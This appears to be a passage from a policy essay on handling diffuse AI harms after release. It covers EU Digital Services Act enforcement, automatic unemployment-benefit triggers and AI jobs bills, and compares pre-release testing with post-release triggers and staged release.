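The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines assess their systemic risks every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The audits mainly check whether a company has met its obligations, rather than how much its product has changed people's opinions or health.

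The European Commission has acted quickly at least once. In April 2024, without first submitting a risk assessment, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and by August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw them. The missing assessment was enough to justify acting, so the Commission didn't have to prove that the app had made anyone addicted.

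Other cases have taken much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, two years later. The fine concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges. Violations in these areas are easier to prove than harm to public debate.

### Unemployment benefits that expand automatically

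In 1970 the US Congress created Extended Benefits, which pays unemployed people for longer when unemployment in their state is high. Under one optional trigger, the state's rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

Suppose a state's unemployment rate rises from 5% to 9% and stays there. After two years, the rate is no higher than in either of the previous two years, so the extra unemployment benefits stop, although jobs are as scarce as before. This threatened benefits in many states after the 2008 financial crisis, until Congress temporarily let states compare against a third year. A slow decline caused by AI could be missed in the same way if it is measured only against recent years.

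Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that the programme's triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. In MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Jonathan Gruber says that Congress extends benefits at the last minute, or a week or two after they run out. He argues that automatic triggers would remove this uncertainty at little extra cost, because Congress extends benefits anyway.

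Automatic triggers aren't clearly better timed, though. In simulations by Gruber, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Peter Ganong, triggers that fired at the very start of a recession extended benefits when the labour market was healthier than it had usually been during past extensions. Congress's improvised extensions in the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions compared well with common proposals for automatic ones.

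### Proposals tied to AI and jobs

Anthropic proposes three tiers of response, based mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it suggests measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits and support rules that manage how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it considers new taxes and long-term income support. US unemployment has reached 10% only three times since 1948, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, so rules to slow job losses would take effect only once unemployment was as high as in a very severe recession.

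American lawmakers have chosen other unemployment levels as triggers. *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (Axios, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill with "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden under which benefits could last 52 weeks, up from at most 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5%. A House bill would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or their AI revenue, whichever yields more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2% and 3%, which would rise with unemployment.

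None of these triggers can distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by an ordinary recession. This is acceptable for unemployment benefits, because people need money whatever the reason they lost their jobs. It is harder to justify for the tax, since a housing crash would also raise AI companies' rates. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth argues that the tax would raise little money if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong. This is only partly right, because AI companies could sell a great deal without putting many people out of work.

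Some proposals use indicators closer to AI's likely effects. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a New York congressional candidate's plan to share AI's gains with the public. The plan's triggers, listed in Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast*, include falling workforce participation, falling wages in affected sectors, and rapid productivity growth without matching job growth. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company is funding a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would respond to broad changes in a single occupation, and a commission that will connect indicators of disruption to policy responses. Both projects are due to report in 2027. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also calls for support that expands once "defined thresholds" are passed, but does not specify them.

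Unemployment insurance is also a weak response because it replaces lost wages, so a young person who has never had a job usually can't claim it. Fewer first jobs are the clearest sign of AI's effects so far. Anthropic would pay people who can't find a first job, but only in its 10% tier. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that the system was designed for temporary losses of income, not for lasting changes in the economy's structure.

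Nobody seems to have proposed an equivalent numerical trigger for persuasion or public trust, which have no agreed monthly statistic. Canada's election protocol, adopted in 2019, relies instead on a panel of five senior officials, who warn the public if they judge that interference threatens a free and fair election. The panel issued no warning in 2019 or 2021. A public inquiry later found foreign interference in both elections, though not enough to change which party won. Without an agreed threshold, it is hard to tell whether the panel was right to stay silent.

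### How a harm can outgrow the response

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that the harm grows in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harm doubles every six months, that it takes a year to detect, and that the response takes another year:

growth before the response = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(24 ÷ 6) = 16

The harm is 16 times as large by the time anyone acts. A subsidy designed for the original problem would be far too small.

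Some harms grow more slowly than in this example. The employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI widened from 15% to 19% in about a year. At the same proportional rate, a two-year delay would make the gap about 60% larger. Growth also has limits. For example, a chatbot that already reaches 20% of adults can reach at most five times as many. But METR found that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, so a harm that closely followed capability could grow even faster than in the example.

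David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a council can easily decline to let software sort its letters, but after five years of using the software, it may no longer have clerks who know how to do the job.

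Some harms also last after the cause is gone. People who graduate in a recession tend to earn less for years, even after the economy recovers. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption to the labour market could cause instability much harder to address than the early stages of automation would have been.

Monitoring also depends on companies' data. Senator Warner's office (2025) describes a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job effects every quarter. Even with such a law, employers would have some discretion over which layoffs to attribute to AI, and an insurer that simply hires fewer trainees would have no layoffs to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites a breach of an Australian government health portal as an example of the risk of underreporting. Companies that might not report a breach are even less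 likely to report a gradual change they haven't tried to measure.

Governments can be slow to act even when they have the data. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) announced a plan to tie the length of benefits to economic conditions. In July 2025 Wyden introduced another overhaul bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to committee. In October 2026 he introduced the bill with the 8.5% trigger. Gruber blames part of the general reluctance on budget rules, which count automatic benefits as new spending even though Congress usually ends up paying for extensions.

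### Acting sooner

Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets people argue about what to do while the harm is still small. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the example above.

| Change | Months to detect | Months to respond | Growth before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 16 times |
| Trigger agreed in advance | 12 | 1 | 4.5 times |
| Agreed trigger and faster data | 6 | 1 | 2.2 times |
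| Early measures slow doubling to once a year | 12 | 12 | 4 times |

A one-month response is realistic only if the systems that deliver it already work. Anthropic notes that many states run unemployment insurance on outdated systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. The New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026) warns that new programmes for AI job losses would invite fraud again. This risk is a good reason to improve identity checks before a crisis, when officials have time to test them.

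Better payment systems are one cheap early measure that would help in any recession. Evermore (2026) argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that governments can act without knowing how many people AI will displace, or how quickly. The argument is convincing for payment systems and better statistics, but less so for expensive programmes that would be wasted if the job losses never came.

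Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a model available gradually. If 5% of users get a new feature first and the harm among them grows sixteenfold, the total is still only 80% of what a full release would have caused on its first day. If the developer chooses the 5% at random, the other users also form a comparison group. But few companies would hold back a popular product for two years, and a small group may be too small to reveal a subtle effect. Staged release also works poorly for harms that depend on widespread use. A court that can handle AI-written complaints from 5% of users might not cope when everyone can generate them.

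### Comparison with thresholds before release

| | Threshold before release | Trigger after release |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delays or blocks a model that would have done little harm | Spends money or restricts use without need, but can usually be reversed |
| Missed harm | Harm that appears only in widespread use | Harm that grows too fast or can't be undone |
| Main costs | Testing, safeguards and delayed benefits | Data collection, public staff and support payments |
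| Who bears the burden | Developers and people who would have used the model | Taxpayers and people harmed before the trigger fires |

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes a similar trade-off in employment policy. Overreacting to fears of job losses could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without help. GovAI suggests policies that governments can scale up or down as AI's effects become clearer.

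In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend resilience partly by objecting that limits on releases penalise companies whose tools other people misuse. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for ordinary use. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, its developer made the faulty product, and it seems fair for the developer to pay for correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that American governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming", partly because resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. Relying on it instead of limits on release is risky, because it works well only if governments become much better organised than they are now.

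Checks before release and regulation after it can work together. Lawfare points to aviation, where regulators approve an aircraft before it flies and also set rules for maintenance, pilots and passengers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs government power to block dangerous deployments with its economic framework. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that good evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

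A sensible approach to diffuse harms would combine tests before release with triggers after it. The tests would cover problems that a developer can find and fix quickly, such as wrong voting deadlines or a willingness to argue for violence. The triggers would cover effects that depend on how people use the model, such as changes in hiring or delays in public offices. The developer and the government would need to record a baseline for these triggers before launch.
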